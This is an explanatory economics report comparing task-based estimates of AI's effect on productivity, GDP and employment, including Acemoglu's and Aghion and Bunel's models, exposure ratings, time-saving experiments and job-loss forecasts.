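The estimates multiply four inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the other three. Raising the exposed share from 20 to 60 percent adds 1.3 percentage points to Acemoglu's estimate, but lowering it from 60 to 20 percent subtracts 4.6 points from Aghion and Bunel's. The last column avoids this by using the logarithms of the ratios, which add up to the logarithm of the whole gap.

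Four fifths of the gap between the two estimates comes from the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of those where using it is profitable. Acemoglu expects firms to use AI profitably in 4.6 percent of the economy, and Aghion and Bunel expect 30 percent. Their estimates of how much AI saves where firms use it are much closer.

Aghion and Bunel object in particular to the 23 percent figure, which comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). They argue that using it for the whole decade means assuming AI won't get any cheaper. They expect computing costs to fall by 22 percent a year, which would make AI profitable for about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. Acemoglu concedes that applying a computer vision figure to all AI is a significant step, but he had no comparable figure for other kinds. He also argues that cheaper chips don't reduce the cost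 of automating a task by the same percentage, since firms have to pay for programming and data too. The objection to holding costs constant is still strong, because costs are unlikely to stay the same for ten years.

Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, which is toward the optimistic end of the evidence they reviewed. They give ranges of 18.5 to 68 percent for the exposed share, 23 to 80 percent for the profitable share and 27 to 40 percent for the labor saving, which together imply gains of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it combines the highest labor saving with an exposed share near the top of its range. Using the midpoint of each range instead gives about 0.43 points a year.

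The same framework gives different estimates when applied to other data. The AI company Anthropic applied it to records of how people use its Claude models and estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026).

### From productivity to GDP

Because firms invest more when TFP rises, GDP rises by more than TFP does. Acemoglu uses a capital share of 43 percent and first assumes that capital grows in step with output. The TFP gain of 0.66 percent initially raises output by the same percentage. Firms then add 0.66 percent more capital, which raises output by another 0.28 percent (0.43 × 0.66). They respond to this extra output by adding another 0.28 percent of capital, and so on:

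0.66 + 0.28 + 0.12 + 0.05 + … = 0.66 / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 1.16 percent

The GDP gain is therefore about 1.75 times the TFP gain. Aghion and Bunel do not make this conversion, but on the same assumptions their 6.8 percent TFP gain would become a GDP gain of about 12 percent, or a little over 1 percentage point a year. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) list both estimates as labor productivity gains of 0.1 percentage points a year for Acemoglu and about 1 point for Aghion and Bunel.

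Automation may require more investment than this, because a task that moves from people to software needs new capital. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation technologies, Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain rises from 1.16 to 1.56 percent. In his model, the additional 0.4 percentage points do not make households better off, because households consume less to fund the extra investment. The calculation assumes that firms complete this investment within ten years, which he considers optimistic.

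### Tasks that are hard to learn

The 27 percent saving comes from experiments on short business writing and customer service chats, which are tasks that suit AI. Acemoglu argues that AI will save less on many other exposed tasks. He calls a task easy to learn if people can reliably tell whether the result is good and a simple rule connects actions to results. Examples include boiling an egg and confirming the identity of someone locked out of an account.

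The cause of a persistent cough is hard to find because many conditions can produce one, and they interact with the patient's history. AI has no large collection of confirmed diagnoses and cures to learn from, so it has to imitate doctors. Without a clear measure of success, nobody can pick out the best doctors for it to imitate, so its performance will tend toward the average doctor's.

Acemoglu classifies about 73 percent of the exposed work as easy. For the rest he assumes a labor saving of 7 percent, half of what the customer service experiment found. Multiplied by the labor share, the savings are 14.4 percent of total cost on easy tasks and 3.7 percent on hard ones:

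0.046 × (0.726 × 0.144 + 0.274 × 0.037) = 0.0053, or 0.53 percent

With the usual investment response, this becomes a GDP gain of 0.93 percent, or 1.4 percent with heavy investment.

Acemoglu acknowledges that the 7 percent is a guess, but the result isn't sensitive to it. Even if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the TFP gain would be 0.48 percent. Reducing Aghion and Bunel's estimate in the same proportion as Acemoglu's would leave it at about 5.5 percent, so the distinction between easy and hard tasks explains little of the disagreement between the papers.

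The boundary between easy and hard tasks is also likely to move. According to AI Frontiers, the economist Anton Korinek argues that tasks range continuously from easy to hard. If so, the 73 percent describes one generation of AI and will rise as the technology improves. One of Acemoglu's own examples also suggests that fewer tasks are hard for AI than his definition implies. No simple rule predicts how a protein folds, but DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict it better than people could, because scientists could check the answers and the system had enough computing power. Acemoglu's argument is therefore most convincing for work whose success is hard to measure, such as advising a client or raising a child.

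### Harmful new tasks

GDP includes anything people pay for, even if it leaves them worse off. Acemoglu worries that AI will create new activities of this kind, such as addictive social media, manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. He estimates the damage but calls his estimate very speculative.

The estimate starts from an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, the students valued a month's access at $53 if everyone else stayed on the platform, but they would have paid $19 a month to have everyone they knew, including themselves, leave it. Acemoglu concludes that every $53 of revenue can come with a net loss of $19 to users, or about 36 cents per dollar.

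He then estimates the size of these activities. The revenues of the big social media and search companies equal about 1.64 percent of US GDP, and adding spending on computer security and on the attacks it defends against brings the total to about 2 percent. If AI created new harmful activities on that scale, measured GDP would rise by 2 percent, but people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of GDP (0.02 × 0.36). One passage of the published article misprints this figure as 0.072 percent.

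A loss of 0.72 percent would cancel most of the 0.93 percent GDP gain, but the calculation is much weaker than the rest of the paper. It applies the students' feelings about two apps to all of Google's advertising revenue and assumes that AI will add harmful activity as large as those existing industries. Acemoglu keeps the result separate from his productivity estimates. The calculation shows that GDP growth can overstate how much people gain from AI, but it is poor evidence about the size of the overstatement.

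### What the estimates leave out

Critics most often object that Acemoglu assumes AI will stay near its 2023 abilities. This objection largely holds for the savings, which come from experiments with ChatGPT-3.5 and other systems of that period that today's models far surpass. It applies less to the exposed share, which includes tasks that future software built on those language models might do. Acemoglu also tested more optimistic inputs. Including an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster raises the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, the profitable share could reach 30 percent and the gain about 0.9 percent. Making both changes, which he does not do, gives about 1.2 percent.

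This objection concerns only the inputs. Anyone who expects more capable AI can enter a larger exposed share, a larger profitable share and larger savings, and the formula will produce a larger gain. According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu said in June 2026 that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do essentially everything people can do). Acemoglu doubts that AGI is near, and *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he also rejects predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI of widespread automation within a few years. His low productivity estimate depends on this view of AI as much as on anything in economics. Lichtenberg gives the estimate as 0.55 percent, close to the published 0.53, so Acemoglu has not revised it for newer models.

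The formula cannot fully account for the benefits of faster research. Suppose an economy spends 3 percent of its output on research, and AI makes that research 10 percent cheaper. The formula gives a gain of 0.3 percent, the same as for an equal saving on cleaning or bookkeeping. But the resulting discoveries also make other tasks more productive for years afterward, and no share of current spending measures that benefit.

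Acemoglu leaves out the gains from faster research because he thinks AI is unlikely to transform science on a large scale within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave them out, and suggest that their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. But they add that the gains from AI could also be smaller than they estimate, because a few large firms control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out innovative competitors. Korinek and colleagues provide some support for leaving research out of forecasts for the next few years. In their model, faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in a scenario in which AI raises GDP by 32 percent. They think this is probably an underestimate, since the model lacks some of the ways in which research and automation could speed each other up. Leaving research out is harder to defend over longer periods,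 because discoveries accumulate.

The formula also leaves out gains from new products, because it multiplies each gain by the product's current share of spending, which is zero for a product that doesn't exist yet. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity by more than savings on existing ones. For example, AI could give electricians and nurses reliable information to solve problems they now have to pass on to someone else. He gives three reasons for leaving such gains out: they are hard to measure, the AI industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data, and good results may require new institutions and regulations.

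The gains from useful new tasks are hard to measure, which is a good reason not to put a number on them, but that doesn't make zero the best guess. Acemoglu's prediction about the industry's priorities could be wrong. He also estimates the damage from harmful new tasks but not the benefits of useful ones, so we can't tell from his figures whether new tasks would do more good than harm overall. His 0.66 percent is an upper bound only for savings on existing tasks, and only if his inputs are right.

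An estimate that leaves out the reorganization of firms can miss much of a technology's benefit, as the history of electricity shows. Aghion and Bunel describe how factories in the early 20th century still drove their machines from one central rotating shaft, so similar machines had to stand side by side. Once each machine had its own small electric motor, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. An economist who applied the formula in 1900 would have multiplied the share of factory costs spent on power by the expected saving on power, and would have missed most of the eventual gain.

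The formula can include some of the benefit of reorganization as a larger saving per task, but it cannot capture the tasks that reorganized firms drop or invent. Acemoglu treats reorganization as a kind of new task and emphasizes how much it costs at first. He cites a study suggesting that digital technologies can take 20 years to produce benefits. He also notes that fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. That figure is out of date, since most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were using AI. But few of their executives had seen any effect on productivity, which fits Acemoglu's view that firms take longer to benefit from a new technology than to start using it.

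AI might also improve machines at work they already do, such as controlling inventory. Acemoglu leaves this out because generative AI mostly affects tasks that earlier technologies did not automate. Hulten's theorem can account for such improvements, but the four-factor formula can't, because it includes only labor savings. The omission could matter even for tasks AI has only just taken over. Jones and Tonetti, who study past automation, find that switching a task from a worker to an equally expensive machine brings no gain by itself. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people. If AI follows the same pattern, an estimate based on the savings in the first experiments will be too low.

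Aghion and Bunel check their task-based estimate against the productivity gains that followed earlier technologies, which include these omitted effects. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year as electricity spread in the 1920s, and US growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with information technology in the late 1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a time. Their published task-based estimate of 0.68 points is equivalent to about 1.2 points of labor productivity growth, which is within that range. However, the historical method attributes the entire acceleration to one technology and assumes that AI will be about as important.

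Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London reaches a similar figure using data on investment in software and other intangible assets. According to a talk summary from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, he estimates that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe.

Forecasters can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how widely firms would have to use AI to produce a given gain. Suppose someone expects AI to add 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth, or about 10 percent over ten years, through savings on existing tasks. With a labor share of 57 percent and a labor saving of 40 percent, firms would have to use AI profitably in 44 percent of the economy (0.10 divided by the product of 0.57 and 0.40). If the saving is only 27 percent, they would have to use it in 65 percent. Whether such widespread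 use is plausible depends on what AI will be able to do and what it will cost, which forecasters have to estimate from other evidence.

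## Where the task-based numbers come from

Only one of the four inputs to the task-based formula, the labor share, comes from national accounts. The evidence for the exposed share, the profitable share and the labor saving comes from a few studies, and the most influential ones describe AI systems from 2023 or earlier.

### Which tasks AI can speed up

The most cited exposure ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Raters then sorted the tasks into three groups:

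- **Not exposed.** A language model saves little time or lowers the quality of the work.
- **Directly exposed.** Someone using ChatGPT or a similar tool could do the task in half the time or less, and whoever receives the result would not notice or care.
- **Exposed with added software.** The model alone is not enough, but a program built on it could halve the time. A chatbot may invent court cases, for example, while a legal research tool can make the same model work from real ones.

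The raters were GPT-4, the researchers, and people who had reviewed language models for OpenAI. The human raters found 15 percent of tasks directly exposed, and GPT-4 found 14 percent. Including tasks that need added software raised the share to 47 percent for the human raters and 56 percent for GPT-4. Acemoglu's 20 percent, which he bases on these ratings, is much closer to the shares that exclude tasks needing added software. The ratings were based on tools that ran on GPT-3.5. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that people still reuse the ratings without mentioning such limits.

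The human raters and GPT-4 agreed much more closely on the total than on individual tasks. They gave the same answer on direct exposure for 81 percent of tasks, but two raters who each randomly marked about 15 percent of tasks as exposed would agree on about 75 percent. Judging from the published figures, GPT-4 marked only about a third of the tasks that people had marked. Such errors partly cancel out in a total for the whole economy, so they distort a growth forecast less than a forecast for one occupation.

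The ratings also don't match the labor saving in Acemoglu's formula. A task counts as exposed only if AI can cut its time by at least half, yet he multiplies the exposed share by a saving of 27 percent. This is defensible because Eloundou and colleagues expected real savings to be smaller than their raters judged. But taken literally, the ratings imply a saving of at least 50 percent, and using 50 percent would raise his TFP gain from 0.66 to about 1.2 percent. The threshold also means that a task AI speeds up by a third counts as unexposed. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a threshold of 25 percent, which includes more of these tasks.

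Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, re-rated the O\*NET tasks for the AI of 2026. They assumed an agent that can plan, browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts, but cannot reach a company's internal systems. They used seven open-weight language models as raters, giving them up to five passages from recent news and research for each task and a description of working conditions in the occupation. The models then split the task into steps and based the rating on the steps that take up most of the time.

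Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did in 2023. However, they placed only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the groups that need added software or image recognition, compared with GPT-4's 41 percent. If such tasks count half, the average exposure score falls from 0.35 to 0.31. The score fell because the newer models were much less likely to count software that nobody has built yet, not because AI became less capable over those three years. When the same models rated the tasks without the passages, the descriptions and the step-by-step procedure, the average was 0.47, so the rating method alone can change measured exposure by half.

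How much credit a rating should give to software that hasn't been built yet depends on the rating's purpose. Mouchel and colleagues regard this as a choice that no data can settle, and it determines whether their index counts more or fewer highly exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do. Little credit seems right for a description of work today, and more for a ten-year forecast, because companies will have time to write the software. An exposed share of 50 percent would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.7 percent.

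Ratings by language models can also be unstable. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) found that changing only the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers changed more than 20 percent of the labels. Giving the model evidence to read reduced this to under 1.6 percent, although a stable rating can still be wrong. A more direct method is to have AI do the work and people judge it. MIT Sloan describes a study in which experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgments of whether AI's work on over 6,000 text-based O\*NET tasks was good enough to use without edits. The study found that AI's performance was high and improving across the board, but these judgments don't measure how much time a worker saves.

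### When automation pays

The 23 percent figure for profitability comes from Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They examined 414 visual tasks, such as checking products for defects, and asked whether a firm would save money by building a computer vision system to replace the people who do them. The calculation has four steps:

1. People familiar with each task say how accurate a worker has to be.
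2. A cost model estimates the price of a system with that accuracy, including data, computing and engineering.
3. Wage and employment statistics show what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task over five years, the assumed life of the system.
4. The task counts as worth automating in firms where the labor costs more than the system.

Visual tasks account for 1.6 percent of labor compensation in US businesses outside farming, and only 23 percent of that is worth automating. In a bakery with five bakers, for example, checking ingredients takes up about 6 percent of a baker's work. A system that did it would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, or $70,000 over five years, but engineering alone would cost $1.77 million at the start and $243,000 a year after that.

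The researchers took the engineering cost from a single case study of a system that made predictions from time series rather than interpreting images. When they varied this and other assumptions, making any one cost more favorable raised the profitable share to 33 percent at most. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share reached 49 percent. Reaching Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent would therefore require much cheaper engineering as well as cheaper computing, though they attribute it to a fall in computing costs.

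Scale matters more than any of these costs. If one supplier built a single system for each task and sold it across the country, automation would be cheaper than workers for tasks that account for 88 percent of the compensation. Svanberg and colleagues doubt this will happen soon, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumors in ultrasound images, and signing up thousands of firms is slow and expensive.

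Language models are already much closer to that situation. One company trains a model and sells it to millions of customers, so a bakery that wants help with its invoices pays for a monthly subscription instead of an engineering team. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language skills carry over between settings better than vision does and that firms have plenty of text to train on. They still expect their model to apply because many firms will have to adapt a system to their own products and procedures, but they don't say how many language tasks need no adaptation. If the profitable share were 88 percent, Acemoglu's estimate would be about 2.5 percent. That share is probably too high, because firms with a cheap subscription still have to pay to fit AI into their work, but 23 percent looks too low for tasks that an off-the-shelf chatbot can handle.

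Another problem is that the 23 percent covers only systems that replace a person on a task. In the experiments behind Acemoglu's labor-saving estimate, people kept doing the task with AI's help, which requires a less accurate system. Much real use of AI works this way. Anthropic (2026) classified 52 percent of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 as augmentation and 45 percent as automation.

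Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the earlier one, add partial automation to the model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. They argue that it is often the cheapest choice in the long run as well, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. They find that firms acting alone would automate about 11 percent of the labor compensation for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation, and that firms sharing systems would automate much more. The 11 percent should not simply replace the 23 percent in the formula, because it appears to count only the labor that AI saves within each task. Multiplying it by a further labor saving would apply the same reduction twice. This study also covers only computer vision, so the profitable share remains the input with the weakest evidence for language models.

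### How much time AI saves

Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of 40 and 14 percent. The 40 percent comes from an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT, who gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. They let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group finished 40 percent faster, and graders rated its texts higher. The 14 percent comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. The gain was much larger for new agents and small for experienced ones.

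Later experiments confirm that the saving depends on who does the work. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) had 1,174 adults solve a business problem with or without an AI assistant. AI improved performance for everyone, but much more for people with less education. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found gains four times as large for less skilled translators as for more skilled ones. An average from one group of workers can therefore be badly wrong for another.

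Merali mainly wanted to measure how much it helps to use a better model. In his experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with none. The translators worked 12.3 percent faster for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by about 8 percent. If AI saved 27 percent of working time in 2023 and the remaining time has fallen by 8 percent a year since, the saving in 2026 is 43 percent (1 − 0.73 × 0.92³), a little more than Aghion and Bunel assume. The 8 percent estimate is imprecise and only just distinguishable from zero by the usual statistical standard, but it suggests that a figure from 2023 is out of date.

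The best-known negative result comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes how 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took about 20 percent longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025 than when they weren't. People who know a large project in detail may gain little from a tool that lacks that knowledge, and they still have to read and correct what it writes.

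METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but considers the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which is making trials of this kind harder to run. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would understate the gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds that AI made the participants 6 percent faster overall and 12 percent faster on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

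Surveys of workers produce smaller estimates than experiments on single tasks because they average over everything a person does at work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found in a representative survey of Korean workers that 51.8 percent use generative AI for work and that it reduces working time by 3.8 percent. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to payroll records. *AI saves about 3% of your hours* (Sumi, 2026) reports their findings that AI saved 2.8 percent of working hours and had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation.

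Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will save 1.2 percent of all labor after ten years (0.046 × 0.27), and Aghion and Bunel's imply 12 percent (0.30 × 0.40). The Korean survey's figure amounts to about 2 percent of all working time, even if it is an average over AI users only. The time workers report saving with AI is therefore already greater than what Acemoglu expects after ten years.

But saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce something. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between the time workers saved and changes in their output, because workers mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job. In that case the formula overstates the gain in measured output. That may change if employers notice the spare time and assign more work or hire fewer people.

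The time savings are also uneven. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. The 9 percent of workers who said that AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved. The average therefore depends heavily on how accurately this small group reports its hours.

### Estimates from records of conversations

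Experiments cover a handful of tasks. AI companies have records of how people use their products for thousands, and in November 2025 Anthropic used such records to estimate the effect on the whole economy:

1. Claude reads 100,000 anonymized conversations. For each, it estimates how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent.
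2. Anthropic matches the conversations to O\*NET tasks and takes the median estimates for each task.
3. It converts each time saving into a productivity gain, the logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with AI. Tasks that don't appear in the sample get a gain of zero.
4. It weights the gains by the share of working time that each task takes up, which Claude also estimates, and by each occupation's share of total wages.
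5. It assumes that the entire economy adopts current AI for these tasks over ten years.

The result is an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth. Software developers contribute 19 percent of the gain. Anthropic describes the calculation as an exercise and not a prediction, because it leaves out slow adoption and better models.

Anthropic's estimate is high because of the 80 percent time saving. A task that takes a fifth of the time has a gain of ln 5, or 1.61, so a total gain of 0.18 over ten years would result if AI sped up tasks worth about 11 percent of wages (0.18 / 1.61). That share is much smaller than the 30 percent of the economy in which Aghion and Bunel expect firms to use AI. If the saving on the same tasks were 27 percent, the gain would be about 0.35 points a year.

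The estimate also depends on the logarithm, which implies that people keep spending as much time as before on the accelerated tasks and get five times as much done. If nobody needs five times as many memos, people will write the same number and spend the saved time on other work. Saving 80 percent of the time on 11 percent of the work would then raise output per hour by about 10 percent over the decade, or a little over 0.9 percentage points a year.

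People also choose which work to bring to AI. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours a week drafting letters, three of them on routine letters that Claude handles well. An 80 percent saving on the routine letters frees 2.4 hours. Anthropic's method measures the saving only on the routine letters but applies it to all drafting, which gives an estimate of 8 hours. The overestimate grows as people become more selective about what they bring to AI.

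A conversation also doesn't show what happens after it ends. If a memo takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, the saving is 80 percent. If the user then spends half an hour checking and rewriting the memo, the saving falls to 47 percent. Applying the same correction to every task would cut the estimate from 1.8 points a year to about 0.7. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and notes that controlled trials have found savings of 14 to 56 percent, and in some cases a loss. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a vendor's summary of the research, Anthropic later lowered the estimate to about 1.0 point to allow for tasks that Claude does not complete reliably.

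Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers did (a correlation of 0.44 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.50). This is useful evidence that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones. It is little help in judging the 80 percent figure, which also depends on how much time people spend with AI and on whether Claude's estimates are accurate on average. Anthropic found that they tend to be too high.

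Other omissions make the estimate too low. Anthropic counts no gain for tasks that people do with competing products or with specialized software, and it assumes that AI will be no better in 2035 than in 2025. The 1.8 points are therefore a poor measure of what the AI of 2025 was doing, and AI could have a larger effect than that.

### The OECD, Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs

Several institutions have built their own versions of the task-based calculation. The table draws on Cunningham's summaries and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's own account.

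| Estimate | Exposure | Adoption | Saving | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 | Share of each sector's tasks that AI can enhance | Scenarios, starting from under 5% of US firms | 30% of a task's cost | 10 years | TFP growth: 0.25 to 0.6 points a year |
| OECD, 2025 | The same, for the G7 countries | Varies by country | Same method | 10 years | Labor productivity growth: 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the US and UK, up to half less elsewhere |
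| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 40% of labor income | 23% of exposed tasks, phased in | 25%, rising to 40% | To 2075 | Level of productivity and GDP: 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to medium difficulty | Widespread | Replaces workers in the most exposed jobs, assists others | 10 years after widespread adoption | Labor productivity growth: just under 1.5 points a year |

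Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD depart furthest from the basic formula. They calculate a gain for each sector and then add two effects that work in opposite directions. When accounting becomes cheaper, so does everything made by firms that buy accounting services, which raises the total gain. But if people don't buy much more accounting, its share of the economy shrinks, and the sectors where AI helps little make up a larger share. Economists call this drag on growth Baumol's disease, and it limits the gain even if AI is extremely good at some tasks.

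Penn Wharton's method is the closest to Acemoglu's, but it estimates the gain year by year. Its exposed share is almost twice his, and its labor saving grows as the technology improves. AI's contribution peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then shrinks as adoption slows. Multiplying its exposed share, profitable share and eventual saving gives 3.7 percent (0.40 × 0.23 × 0.40), the same as its projection for 2075. The match suggests that Penn Wharton applies the saving to the whole cost of a task, whereas Acemoglu applies it only to wages.

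The Goldman Sachs estimate does not account for whether using AI would be profitable. The bank's economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks and assist them where it could do 10 to 49 percent. They also did not specify when the productivity gain would start. Past productivity booms began about 20 years after the key invention, when roughly half of businesses had adopted it, so the 1.5-point gain may describe the 2030s or 2040s better than the 2020s. Comparing it with Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years treats a forecast about a mature technology as one about its early spread.

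These forecasts also rely on similar inputs. Penn Wharton and Acemoglu both took the 23 percent from Svanberg and colleagues. An IMF study of Europe uses an exposed share of 19.9 percent, a profitable share of 23 percent and a saving of 27 percent, in line with Acemoglu's inputs, and estimates a gain of about 1 percent over five years. The three forecasts' agreement on a modest effect adds little to the evidence for it, because a better measurement of when language models save more than they cost would change all three.

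## From automated tasks to wages and unemployment

Task-based estimates measure how much labor AI could save, but not what happens to the people whose labor it saves. Employers may give those people more of the same work, move them to other tasks or lay them off, so a job's exposure to AI does not necessarily mean it will be lost.

### How one saving can cut jobs or create them

Machines displace workers when they take over tasks that people used to do. Two effects can make up for the loss. When work becomes cheaper, prices usually fall and customers buy more. New technology also creates new tasks for people, such as checking an AI system's output.

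In a hypothetical example, a city has 1,000 payroll clerks and 1,000 app developers. AI cuts the time needed for each payroll or app by a third, so each worker can complete 1.5 times as many. Labor is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so both prices fall by a third. Employers have little use for extra payroll services, so payroll orders rise by only 10 percent. But many small businesses that couldn't afford an app before now want one, and app orders double.

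| | Payroll clerks | App developers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time saved per order | One third | One third |
| Increase in orders | 10% | 100% |
| Workers needed with AI | 733 (1,000 × 1.1 / 1.5) | 1,333 (1,000 × 2 / 1.5) |

The same saving eliminates 267 clerk jobs and creates 333 developer jobs. Employment in either occupation would have stayed the same if orders had risen by 50 percent. More generally, employment rises if a price cut of 1 percent increases sales by more than 1 percent. The city gains 66 jobs overall, but the former clerks may not be able to do them.

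New tasks could save some of the clerks' jobs. If employers need 150 full-time workers to investigate errors in the AI's payrolls, the loss falls from 267 jobs to 117. Research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Korinek and colleagues draw on, suggests that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but that there were only about half as many from 1987 to 2017.

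The more of a job AI takes over, the more demand has to grow to keep people employed. Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that people can concentrate on the last 10 percent of a job and become about ten times as productive. But for employment not to fall, customers would have to want about ten times as much. A month later, Amodei argued that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

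An occupation's average exposure also doesn't show how its tasks depend on one another. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that two occupations with the same average can fare differently if one of them has a bottleneck. A building inspector who writes reports in half the time still has to drive to every site, so the number of inspections may hardly change.

### Exposed jobs reported as lost jobs

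In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked machine learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over. They used a statistical model to extend the answers to 702 occupations and concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible and explicitly did not estimate how many jobs firms would automate, but many news reports presented the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The study also rated whole occupations. OECD researchers instead looked at the tasks that individual workers did, and put only 9 percent of US jobs at high risk.

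Goldman Sachs's 2023 report was also misread. It estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation, and headlines reported this as 300 million lost jobs. The figure adds up parts of jobs, so if AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four accountants, the count would rise by one even if all four kept their jobs. The bank's economists expected AI to assist most of the exposed workers and to replace only about 7 percent of US employment.

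Measures of exposure also differ on which jobs are most exposed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that Frey and Osborne's older ratings are highest for office support and for installation, maintenance and repair, while those by Eloundou and colleagues are highest for groups such as finance, computing and education.

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) tested several such measures against records from state unemployment offices. No single measure predicted in which occupations workers were more likely to receive unemployment benefits, but a combination of them did. According to *AI Exposure Scores*, the combination explains about 30 percent of the differences in risk between occupations. Exposure measures therefore seem to help somewhat in predicting job losses, but one set of ratings is a poor basis for a forecast. Earlier predictions about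 offshoring are another reason for caution. Anthropic notes that a prominent study rated about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad, yet employment in most of them grew healthily over the following decade.

### Which occupations economists expect to grow

Karger and colleagues asked economists to rank occupations by how they expected employment to change between 2025 and 2030, and to mark where in the ranking growth gave way to decline. Each economist ranked 10 occupation groups chosen at random from 43. The economists were most optimistic about personal service workers, care workers, health professionals and the armed forces, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers.

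The researchers found no relationship between the share of economists who expected an occupation to grow and the occupation's exposure rating from Eloundou and colleagues. They also found no relationship between the ratings and how much that share changed when economists assumed rapid AI progress.

One possible reason is that economists do not think exposure reduces employment, since it can also make workers more productive and their services cheaper. But employment also depends on factors other than exposure. Assemblers have little exposure to language models, yet economists may expect their jobs to decline because of robots or foreign competition. An aging population needs more nurses whether or not AI writes their notes. Karger and colleagues caution that the economists were forecasting job growth, and that exposure is only one factor in it.

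Comparing the two forecasts should remove most of these other influences, because aging and trade affect both. However, the rapid scenario includes capable robots, which threaten jobs rated as safe from language models. The sample is also small. Each of the 69 economists ranked 10 of 43 occupational groups, which gives about 16 answers per group. If half of those answers predict growth, the margin of error is about plus or minus 25 percentage points. The changes between the two forecasts were too small to distinguish from chance, so a real relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

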